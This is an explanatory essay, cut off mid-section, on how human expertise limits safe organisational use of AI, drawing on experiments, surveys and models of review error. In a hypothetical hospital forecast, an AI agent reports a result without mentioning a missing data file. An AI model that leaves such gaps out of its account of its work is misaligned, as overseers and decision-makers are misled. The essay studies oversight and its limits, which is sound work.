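# Human expertise as a limit on the safe use of AI in organisations

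## What do staff need to know to use AI safely?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Organisations already rely on it heavily. At Google, AI generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it, according to a company figure cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

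Researchers disagree about whether human expertise can keep pace with what AI systems can do, partly because "expertise" covers several abilities that people acquire and lose in different ways.

### Framing, challenge and interpretation

Suppose a hospital's operations team asks an AI system in late November to forecast emergency admissions for January. If the forecast is high, the team will cancel planned surgeries to free beds.

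Framing means deciding what question or task to give the system, with what context, limits and standard of success. The team has already framed this question badly. The number of admissions doesn't determine how many beds are needed, because fifty patients a day who stay nine days each fill far more beds than seventy a day who stay four. A monthly average is also the wrong quantity, because a hospital runs out of beds on particular days. Someone also has to supply facts that are missing from the records, such as the closure of the emergency department across town in December. The system can answer the badly framed question accurately, and nothing in the answer will reveal the mistake. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, infers that as analysis becomes easier to produce, deciding what deserves attention and checking that the analysis addresses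 the relevant problem become relatively more important. Hill offers this as an extension of older theory about the limits of human decision-making, not as a finding.

Challenge means testing an output, finding its errors and getting it changed or rejected. Suppose the system forecasts 62 admissions a day. An analyst who has planned for winter before might test it by having it forecast last January's admissions using only data up to the previous November, then comparing the result with what happened. She might also remember that the hospital changed how it records short stays, which would inflate the recent figures. Getting the forecast changed takes standing as well as skill, which is why bank regulators speak of "effective challenge". The order of work also matters. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on safety engineering, raises the possibility that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated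 analysis becomes anchored to its framing.

 An analyst who reads "62" before thinking about the problem may check the arithmetic and never ask about length of stay.

Interpreting an output means working out what it does and does not show, and what follows for the decision. If the forecast is 62 a day with a range of 54 to 71, the team needs to know whether the range covers the January average or any single day. If it covers the average, many individual days will fall outside it. The forecast also doesn't show how many beds the hospital would gain by cancelling operations. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes that AI be more active where people can check its output against records, for example in suggesting counterexamples and questions, while people keep responsibility for claims and for interpreting results.

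### Two things people call judgement

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common reassurance that machines will do the analysis and people will supply the judgement, because "judgement" covers two different things. One is preference-setting, or knowing what one wants and what counts as success. The other is verification competence, the skill of evaluating what one gets.

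Economists usually mean preference-setting. In the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, a decision-maker chooses an action x to maximise the expected payoff

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

where θ is the uncertain state of the world, s is a prediction, F(θ | s) gives the probabilities of the possible states once the prediction is in, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x in state θ. Better AI improves s. Standard theory assumes that the decision-maker already knows u. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and use "judgment" for the costly work of finding it out. Their example is a bank that suspects a card transaction is fraudulent: it cannot decide until it has worked out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad to pay a thief.

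The hospital has the same problem. Suppose the forecast chance of a surge is 30 per cent. Cancelling operations causes one unit of harm whether or not the surge comes, while carrying on causes none in a quiet month and k units in a surge. The team should cancel if 0.3 × k is greater than 1. If it thinks a surge without spare beds is five times as bad as the cancellations, the expected harm of carrying on is 1.5 and it should cancel. If it thinks the surge is only twice as bad, the same forecast gives an expected harm of 0.6 and the operations should go ahead.

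The hospital's board could choose k without ever having forecast admissions, and a year without touching a spreadsheet would not obviously make it worse at choosing. Verification, however, depends on experience of forecasting. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that expertise arises when people get immediate, accurate feedback from experience, on a task predictable enough for them to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, likewise tie the quality of an intuitive judgement to the predictability of the environment and the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. The analyst senses that 62 is wrong because she has made forecasts and then seen what happened in January. If she stops forecasting, she will no longer get that feedback.

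The contrast is less clear than this suggests. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents another model, in which people can learn a payoff only by experiencing the state in question. A board that has never seen patients waiting overnight in corridors may well choose a poor k. But the board lacks experience of consequences, which it could get without ever practising forecasting.

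There is also disagreement about how much practical experience someone needs to verify work. The sociologists Collins and Evans describe "interactional expertise", which a reviewer in American Scientist glossed as being able to talk the talk without being able to walk the walk. Collins acquired it by studying gravitational-wave physicists, whose experiments he could not perform. Collins and Evans suggest that this kind of expertise matters in processes such as peer review. Physics World's review *spot the physicist* argues for trusting a physicist from another field instead, because having actually done physics would count for more. Even on that view, a checker need not have practised the exact task under review, so it remains unclear how much forecasting someone must do to check forecasts competently.

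Framing draws on both senses of judgement. Choosing the standard of success is a matter of preference, but it takes knowledge of hospitals to notice that the number of admissions is not the same as the number of beds needed. Seeing that a forecast would be useful is perhaps a further ability. It is close to what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call "opportunity judgment", or recognising chances to start or improve a process, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*.

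### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation deprives people of the practice they need to check its work is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised it about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. The designer automates what he can specify and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be hard, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. In an automated plant, the operator's tasks are to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

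People take over an automated process when something has gone wrong, so operators probably need to take unusual actions, and Bainbridge argues that they should be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has taken away their practice. Their timing gets worse, so they may make the process oscillate and then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault or their own clumsiness. Their knowledge of the process fades because efficient recall depends on frequent use, and classroom teaching alone cannot restore it because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act quickly has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied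 on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was in some ways impossible for a human operator. Citing research on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check it. Where engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster than a person could and takes more into account, so nobody can follow the process in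 real time. The operator can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should base that assessment on.

The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives this result formally as a "reliability paradox". She still thought a reliable automatic response was necessary for failures that unfold within seconds, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

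Bainbridge's points about knowledge and monitoring apply to a hospital office, though not all of her argument does. Forecasting takes no manual skill, and she herself concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the system handles the ordinary Januaries, and the team has to forecast the January after the neighbouring department closes, with fewer forecasts of its own to draw on. Time pressure returns with AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that agents produce actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. They summarise Bainbridge's argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it directly to agents.

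### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and not using it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In an older sense, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) traces to Braverman's 1974 work, deskilling means breaking work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. This changes the job, but a person can hold a deskilled job for some time before losing the skill.

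Never-skilling happens when a person doesn't learn a skill because AI did the work they would have learned it from. Natali and colleagues call nearly the same thing "upskilling inhibition". *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds mis-skilling, in which someone acquires flawed skills that are mistaken for real learning. At the hospital, the senior analyst who built forecasts by hand for ten years and then stopped is at risk of deskilling, while the graduate who joined last spring and has never built one is at risk of never-skilling.

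Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, including when it is wrong. To an observer, it can look exactly like skill loss. Gan and Gan distinguish between a reviewer who defers to the aid, a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, and an expert who has not followed the current situation. Any of them might approve the same bad forecast. But the deferring analyst could have caught the error by making her own estimate first, while the deskilled analyst could not, so a manager who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

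How an organisation measures its staff therefore matters. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI system, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without. Gan and Gan observe that a single measurement taken with assistance cannot show whether someone is learning less from the work. For a similar reason, Singh and colleagues define a worker's skill in their model as unaided output. If a hospital's AI-assisted forecasts improve every winter, its analysts may be getting better at forecasting or losing the skill.

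### How much the expertise matters: three positions

Some researchers think human expertise limits how far organisations can safely use AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking it depends on the checker's experience and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. People build that experience by doing the work, so automating the work leaves fewer people able to check it in future. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a narrow tool leaves a person to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context, whereas a general-purpose system takes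 over the analysis itself. Checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that adopting the system was supposed to free. On this view, the hospital should act on only as many forecasts as its analysts can test, even if the system could supply hundreds.

The opposing view is that better AI makes human checking unnecessary for a growing range of tasks. Its supporters can cite Bainbridge's argument that people are poor monitors and cannot keep up with a fast, fully specified process. Machine checking also scales. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what happens if machine checking becomes very cheap, prompted by Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI built for quick, structured decisions. A firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. Practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect to move from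 approving decisions to supervising at a distance, and one spoke of building confidence in a system until it is possible to "incrementally release the human".

Critics reply that a machine checker may share the errors of the machine it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn of such correlated errors, and *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking itself cannot detect mistakes it makes consistently, and that even perfect verification would not settle who accepts responsibility. Hill also accepts only part of the defenders' position: scoring an output against a criterion may come to take little effort, while deciding which criteria matter and authorising action will still take a lot. On shared errors, defenders fairly answer that human reviewers have common assumptions too, and that a check need not come from a similar model, since the hospital can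 score forecasts against the patients who actually arrived. Catalini and colleagues partly concede this, because their model counts a check as work that machines can do once it becomes measurable, as with a software test. The two sides still disagree about how much work such checks cannot cover, and for how long.

A third group values expertise mainly as a fallback, so that people can do the work when the AI system fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle. Singh and colleagues give the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which complete rides alone but call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. They treat skill as an investment. If the AI does the job better, keeping a worker involved lowers output today, and the firm benefits only if it needs the skill later or can use it to attract staff. On this view, staff at the hospital would not have to check every forecast,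 as long as someone could produce one by hand during an outage. Gan and Gan instead assume that human expertise also adds information while the automated check is working.

The fallback position depends on somebody noticing when the fallback is needed. Everyone notices an outage, but a forecast that leaves out the closed department across town looks like any other forecast, and the analyst best placed to spot the omission no longer checks. Bainbridge described an equivalent problem in process control, where an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

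## Can staff choose the right tasks for AI and read its answers correctly?

Language models often fail without any obvious sign, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Whoever sets a task therefore has to judge beforehand whether the model can do it. In 2023 a large experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested how professionals cope with this.

### The consultants' experiment

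*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 BCG consultants, about 7 per cent of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. The AI system was GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The paper first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and the final version was published in a journal in March 2026.

Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. In one half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They were given 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more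 tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated their answers more than 30 per cent higher. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the weaker half at baseline improved by 31 per cent and the stronger half by 11 per cent.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong when given the instructions and all the materials. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the prompt training. On average, access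 to AI made a correct answer 19 percentage points less likely. The consultants did not have to use the model's answer, and they knew that their results could affect their bonuses.

The prompt training slightly improved the quality of the shoe work, but showed no sign of helping anyone notice that GPT-4's answer to the brand case was wrong. It may have made people less likely to notice, although the evidence for a difference between the AI groups with and without training is weak (p ≈ 0.08).

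The experiment doesn't isolate framing, so the 19 points may not all be due to framing the task badly. A consultant could have avoided the error by asking GPT-4 only to summarise the sales figures and reading the interviews herself, or by giving it the whole case and catching the mistake afterwards. The researchers also tested only one task of this kind, which they chose because GPT-4 failed at it. The result shows how much harm using GPT-4 for an unsuitable task can do, but not how often consultants meet such tasks.

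### A boundary that is hard to see and keeps moving

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard other people find it, which is a poor guide to how well a language model will do it. GPT-4 was good at generating ideas, which many people would have expected to be hard for a machine, while some models of the period were poor at basic arithmetic.

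The paper gives three reasons why workers cannot easily predict where the boundary lies. First, models have abilities that their developers did not deliberately build, and these abilities change quickly. Second, models are directly useful across a wide range of expert work, so a consultant who has just received a good market analysis has some reason to expect a good brand strategy. Third, their errors are plausible, and developers offered little guidance on which jobs the models suited, so people learned by trial and error. Learning this way requires seeing the errors, and someone who recommends the wrong brand may not find out for years, if ever.

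The boundary has moved a long way since 2023. Margondai and colleagues cite GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. When researchers built it in late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65 per cent and the best model 39 per cent, but within roughly a year leading models had overtaken the experts. Progress also seems to be accelerating. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

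We should not therefore assume that a current model would fail the brand case, but current models can still fall short on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

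Staff can now underestimate AI as well as overestimate it. Someone who learned in 2024 that AI could not combine a spreadsheet with interview notes may still withhold that work, though AI now does it well. A colleague impressed by AI's coding may trust it with a vague assignment that it will do badly. Specialists also have trouble keeping up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities they track are also becoming harder to measure.

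### Developers misjudged how much AI helped them

People might still choose tasks well if they could tell where AI had helped them before. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which experienced programmers could not. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

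This was a small trial with the tools of early 2025, and other trials from that period and earlier had different results. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists one in which developers finished a task 55 per cent faster with AI and another in which they spent about 21 per cent less time. The slowdown may apply only to experts working on code they already knew well. The developers' misperception is more troubling for anyone choosing tasks, because these developers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them.

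METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including coding agents. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the original trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new recruits were about 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

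METR regards these figures as unreliable. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

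So the 19 per cent slowdown is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed, but that doesn't mean programmers have become good at judging this effect. Slight evidence suggests they have some skill at picking tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12 per cent speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall. The reanalysis is limited by the gaps in METR's data.

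Workers still report much larger gains from AI than studies have measured. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI had made them three times as fast, at the median, and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

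METR has since tried a design that prevents developers from withholding tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a METR pilot, randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them up to eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that newer models help more, though the pilot had no group working without AI. Because everyone worked on the same task, it also cannot show whether people choose the right tasks for AI.

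### What people hand over and what they keep

Outside experiments, few people have time to test which tasks AI does well, so they divide the work in other ways. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed software developers at Microsoft in August 2026 and analysed 331 responses. They asked what AI now lets developers do that they could not do before, not what developers delegate, so their evidence on delegation comes from individual remarks and the researchers' earlier studies. Developers tended to hand over work they found tedious and keep work they had to answer for. One described being "the gatekeeper of my development work". In the earlier studies, developers were least willing to let AI act for them where they felt accountable for the outcome.

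Developers can reasonably consider tedium and accountability, but they can't use either to judge whether the model can do the job. Interview notes are tedious to read, but they contained the answer to the BCG case. Going through the hospital's old admissions records is dull, but that is how an analyst would notice that the hospital had changed how it records short stays. If an organisation automates whatever its staff find boring, they may lose some of their chances to come across important facts.

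Choudhuri and colleagues argue that AI can do work it can't reliably check, so the developer has to do the checking that AI can't. This may be hardest when AI takes developers furthest beyond their own abilities, because someone who could not have written the code may also struggle to see what is wrong with it. In 24.2 per cent of responses, developers described working beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. Some wrote code in languages they didn't know, and engineers who had worked only on servers built user interfaces.

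The researchers warn that developers may become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer follow. One respondent relied on domain knowledge to catch fabrications and worried that, as it went stale, "the chances that I miss something increase". But the survey recorded what people said about their work and did not test it, so the warning is only a plausible prediction. Some developers had begun to write down their judgement as tests and conditions that an agent's work must meet before it counts as finished, and one expected most of engineering to become refining such criteria. Only 2.7 per cent of responses mentioned setting standards for AI's work, though an open question will miss people who do this without thinking of it as new.

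Many recruiters seem to let AI set the standards for judging candidates. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that hiring decisions remained theirs, yet many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for scoring candidates. One director of recruitment insisted that his firm did not use AI for "real decisions", but he also described how Google's Gemini transcribed a conversation with the hiring manager, identified its themes and produced the questions and rubric, leaving his staff little to do.

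A rubric defines what counts as a good candidate, so it is part of the framing. If recruiters let AI write it, they can end up applying criteria that nobody chose, even if they make every final decision themselves. The same director recalled that his team used a rubric without noticing that item seven did not belong, which distorted the ranking of candidates.

The recruiters also disagreed about which tasks AI should not do. One did not trust AI to screen applicants at all, and another wanted no AI in interviews. A third, with one year of experience, thought there was probably something she shouldn't use it for but could not think what. A senior recruiter passed candidates to the next stage "almost blindly" once an AI agent had approved them. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions, but being responsible did not mean she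 had checked its decisions.

Many recruiters had limited freedom to choose when to use AI. One company had made it a corporate goal for the following year to use AI to raise productivity, and managers had told each member of staff to look for ways to use it more. Better individual judgement about which tasks suit AI will not help much if the organisation has already decided that staff should use it more. These accounts come from a small group, and Surati and colleagues did not compare the quality of hires made with and without AI, but the accounts do show that people can hand over the framing of a decision to AI without realising it.

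### Credible incorrectness

Staff can choose a suitable task for AI and still misread its answer. The UK Government Actuary's Department (GAD), which advises public bodies on matters such as pension liabilities, calls this problem "credible incorrectness". Alderson, in *Making artificial intelligence work professionally in the Government Actuary's Department (GAD)*, uses the term for AI answers that are wrong but so confident and well written that readers believe them.

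In the BCG experiment, graders who did not know the right answer scored each brand recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, even when they had picked the wrong brand. Wrong answers written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those written with GPT-4 scored roughly one and a half points more, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A clear, well-organised memo is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought the problem through, and managers who have relied on it for years may be slow to adjust. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was mostly 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right, though newer models may do better.

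GAD responded by designing procedures before building tools. When the output is more important or the judgement they are asking AI to make is harder, its staff define the task more tightly, require stronger evidence and involve people more. They also break complex decisions into smaller steps, so that a mistake shows up in one step instead of being hidden in a polished conclusion. For each use they follow a framework called RIDA (role, instruct, data, audit). They define what the AI is to do, give it specific directions, supply relevant and structured information, and keep a record that a person can review.

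At the hospital, the system's role might be to forecast demand for beds. The instructions would specify the number of occupied beds on each day in January instead of average monthly admissions. The data would include lengths of stay and the date when the recording of short stays changed, and the audit record would show the system's inputs and outputs. A manager who read "62" could then trace the figure to its inputs and would know whether it meant admissions or occupied beds.

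Most of RIDA concerns framing, which seems right, because an answer is much easier to interpret when the reader knows exactly what someone asked and what material the system had. But the framework depends on what its users know. If nobody remembers that the emergency department across town is closing, the forecast will not account for the closure, even if the audit record is accurate.

GAD also expects only modest time savings. Its team thinks it unrealistic to cut a ten-hour process to one hour, and aims for eight hours with output that is 20 per cent better. Staff have used the approach for several tasks, including an independent check on whether pension liabilities look reasonable. The department describes these uses as early successes but gives no error rates, so its method is a sensible precaution but still unproven.

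### What a report leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than credible incorrectness, which puts a false statement on the page where a knowledgeable reader might spot it. One of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed described telling an AI tool to summarise a candidate's experience with large corporate clients and copying the result into the candidate's scorecard. Such a summary could be accurate and still omit the candidate's most revealing answer, if that answer concerned something else. Another recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers. He said the full transcripts were available, but it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read them.

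A report could also leave out something that went wrong during the work. Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to collect three years of admissions records and produce the January forecast. The file for last January is missing, so the agent uses the other months and reports 62 admissions a day without mentioning the missing file. A manager who checks the report line by line will find no errors, because the arithmetic is correct and the method is standard. The manager may then decide whether to cancel operations without knowing that the forecast uses no data from the most recent January.

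To find the gap, the manager first has to work out what a complete job would have required, such as which months of records, which hospital sites and which checks, and then look for each in the report. That takes some knowledge of how people make forecasts. It also helps if she framed the task herself, because a manager who let the AI system choose the data and method has no list of her own to compare with the report.

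## Does a human check improve AI-assisted decisions?

A hospital manager who knows what a complete forecast requires can send back an incomplete one. She can also overrule a sound forecast because it contradicts her instinct, and the hospital would then have done better without her review. It is easy to count the errors a reviewer catches and overlook the good outputs she makes worse.

### How review can add errors

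Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its outputs wrong. A reviewer looks at every output, corrects a share d of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. The share still wrong after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − d) is the AI errors she missed and (1 − e)f is the new errors she introduced.

In an invented example, the reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and spoils one in twenty of the right ones (f = 0.05). If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 200 errors. She fixes 100 of them but spoils 40 of the 800 right outputs, which leaves 140 errors and cuts the error rate to 14 per cent. If the AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, she fixes 10 of the 20 errors but spoils 49 of the 980 right outputs, which raises the error rate to 5.9 per cent.

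Review reduces error only if she fixes more outputs than she spoils, which means that ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives

d/f > (1 − e)/e

For this reviewer d/f is 10, so she helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 9 per cent of the time. For the system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, d/f would have to exceed 49. Even if she caught every error, her d/f would be only 20. If she still caught half of the errors, she could spoil no more than about 1 per cent of the right outputs. As AI improves, knowing when to leave an output alone matters more.

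The model assumes that every output is plainly right or wrong, that review takes no time, and that e, d and f don't affect one another. In practice, a reviewer may check less carefully when the system is rarely wrong, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Both would lower d, although a reviewer who defers more will also spoil fewer correct outputs.

The model also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an AI error that the reviewer misses does c times as much harm as one she introduces, the condition becomes d/f > (1 − e)/(ce). With the 2 per cent system, the same reviewer is then worth having if c is greater than 4.9. If the hospital's AI errs mostly by missing surges and its reviewer errs mostly by cancelling operations needlessly, a team that thinks a missed surge is five times as bad as a needless cancellation would be right to keep her, though by a small margin.

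### What the experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

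The effect sizes are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts results measured in different units on one scale. People working with AI had a g of +0.64 compared with people alone, and −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) compared with whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the two.

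In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Whether this combination helped depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = +0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

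They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested different tasks using the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

The AI's error rate, e in the model, was 27 per cent on both tasks. On the birds, participants brought the error rate down to 10 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31 per cent, so participants must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any mistakes. We therefore can't tell from an AI's error rate alone whether a human check will help.

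The average of −0.23 is also a poor guide to any particular bank or hospital. An estimated 97.7 per cent of the variation between results (the I² statistic) was due to something other than sampling error. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (+0.19), though the true value may be zero. The benchmark is also demanding, because an organisation can use the better of the human and the AI only if it knows in advance which one that is.

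Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments also predate the leading language models, and that many used simple classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone (g = +0.53). In the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20.

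So the age of the systems in the 2024 analysis does not explain its result. But the new analysis also has limits. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few of them can have tested this year's models. Results again varied widely between experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, and had a model from another company check a further 30. Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

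Berger, Burton and colleagues think the poor average result for human–AI combinations partly reflects how researchers design experiments (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions the combination did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (+0.12), and without feedback it did worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

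The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback (−0.31) and a gain when they did (+0.30), though the gain is estimated from only 24 effect sizes and the true value may be zero. The reason may be that people need to see how often persuasive explanations accompany wrong answers before they can benefit from them. But no study assigned feedback at random, so the evidence is only correlational. Many jobs, such as consulting, also offer little feedback of this kind.

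### People accept wrong advice

In the model, a reviewer who accepts wrong advice has a low d. The most striking evidence on this comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

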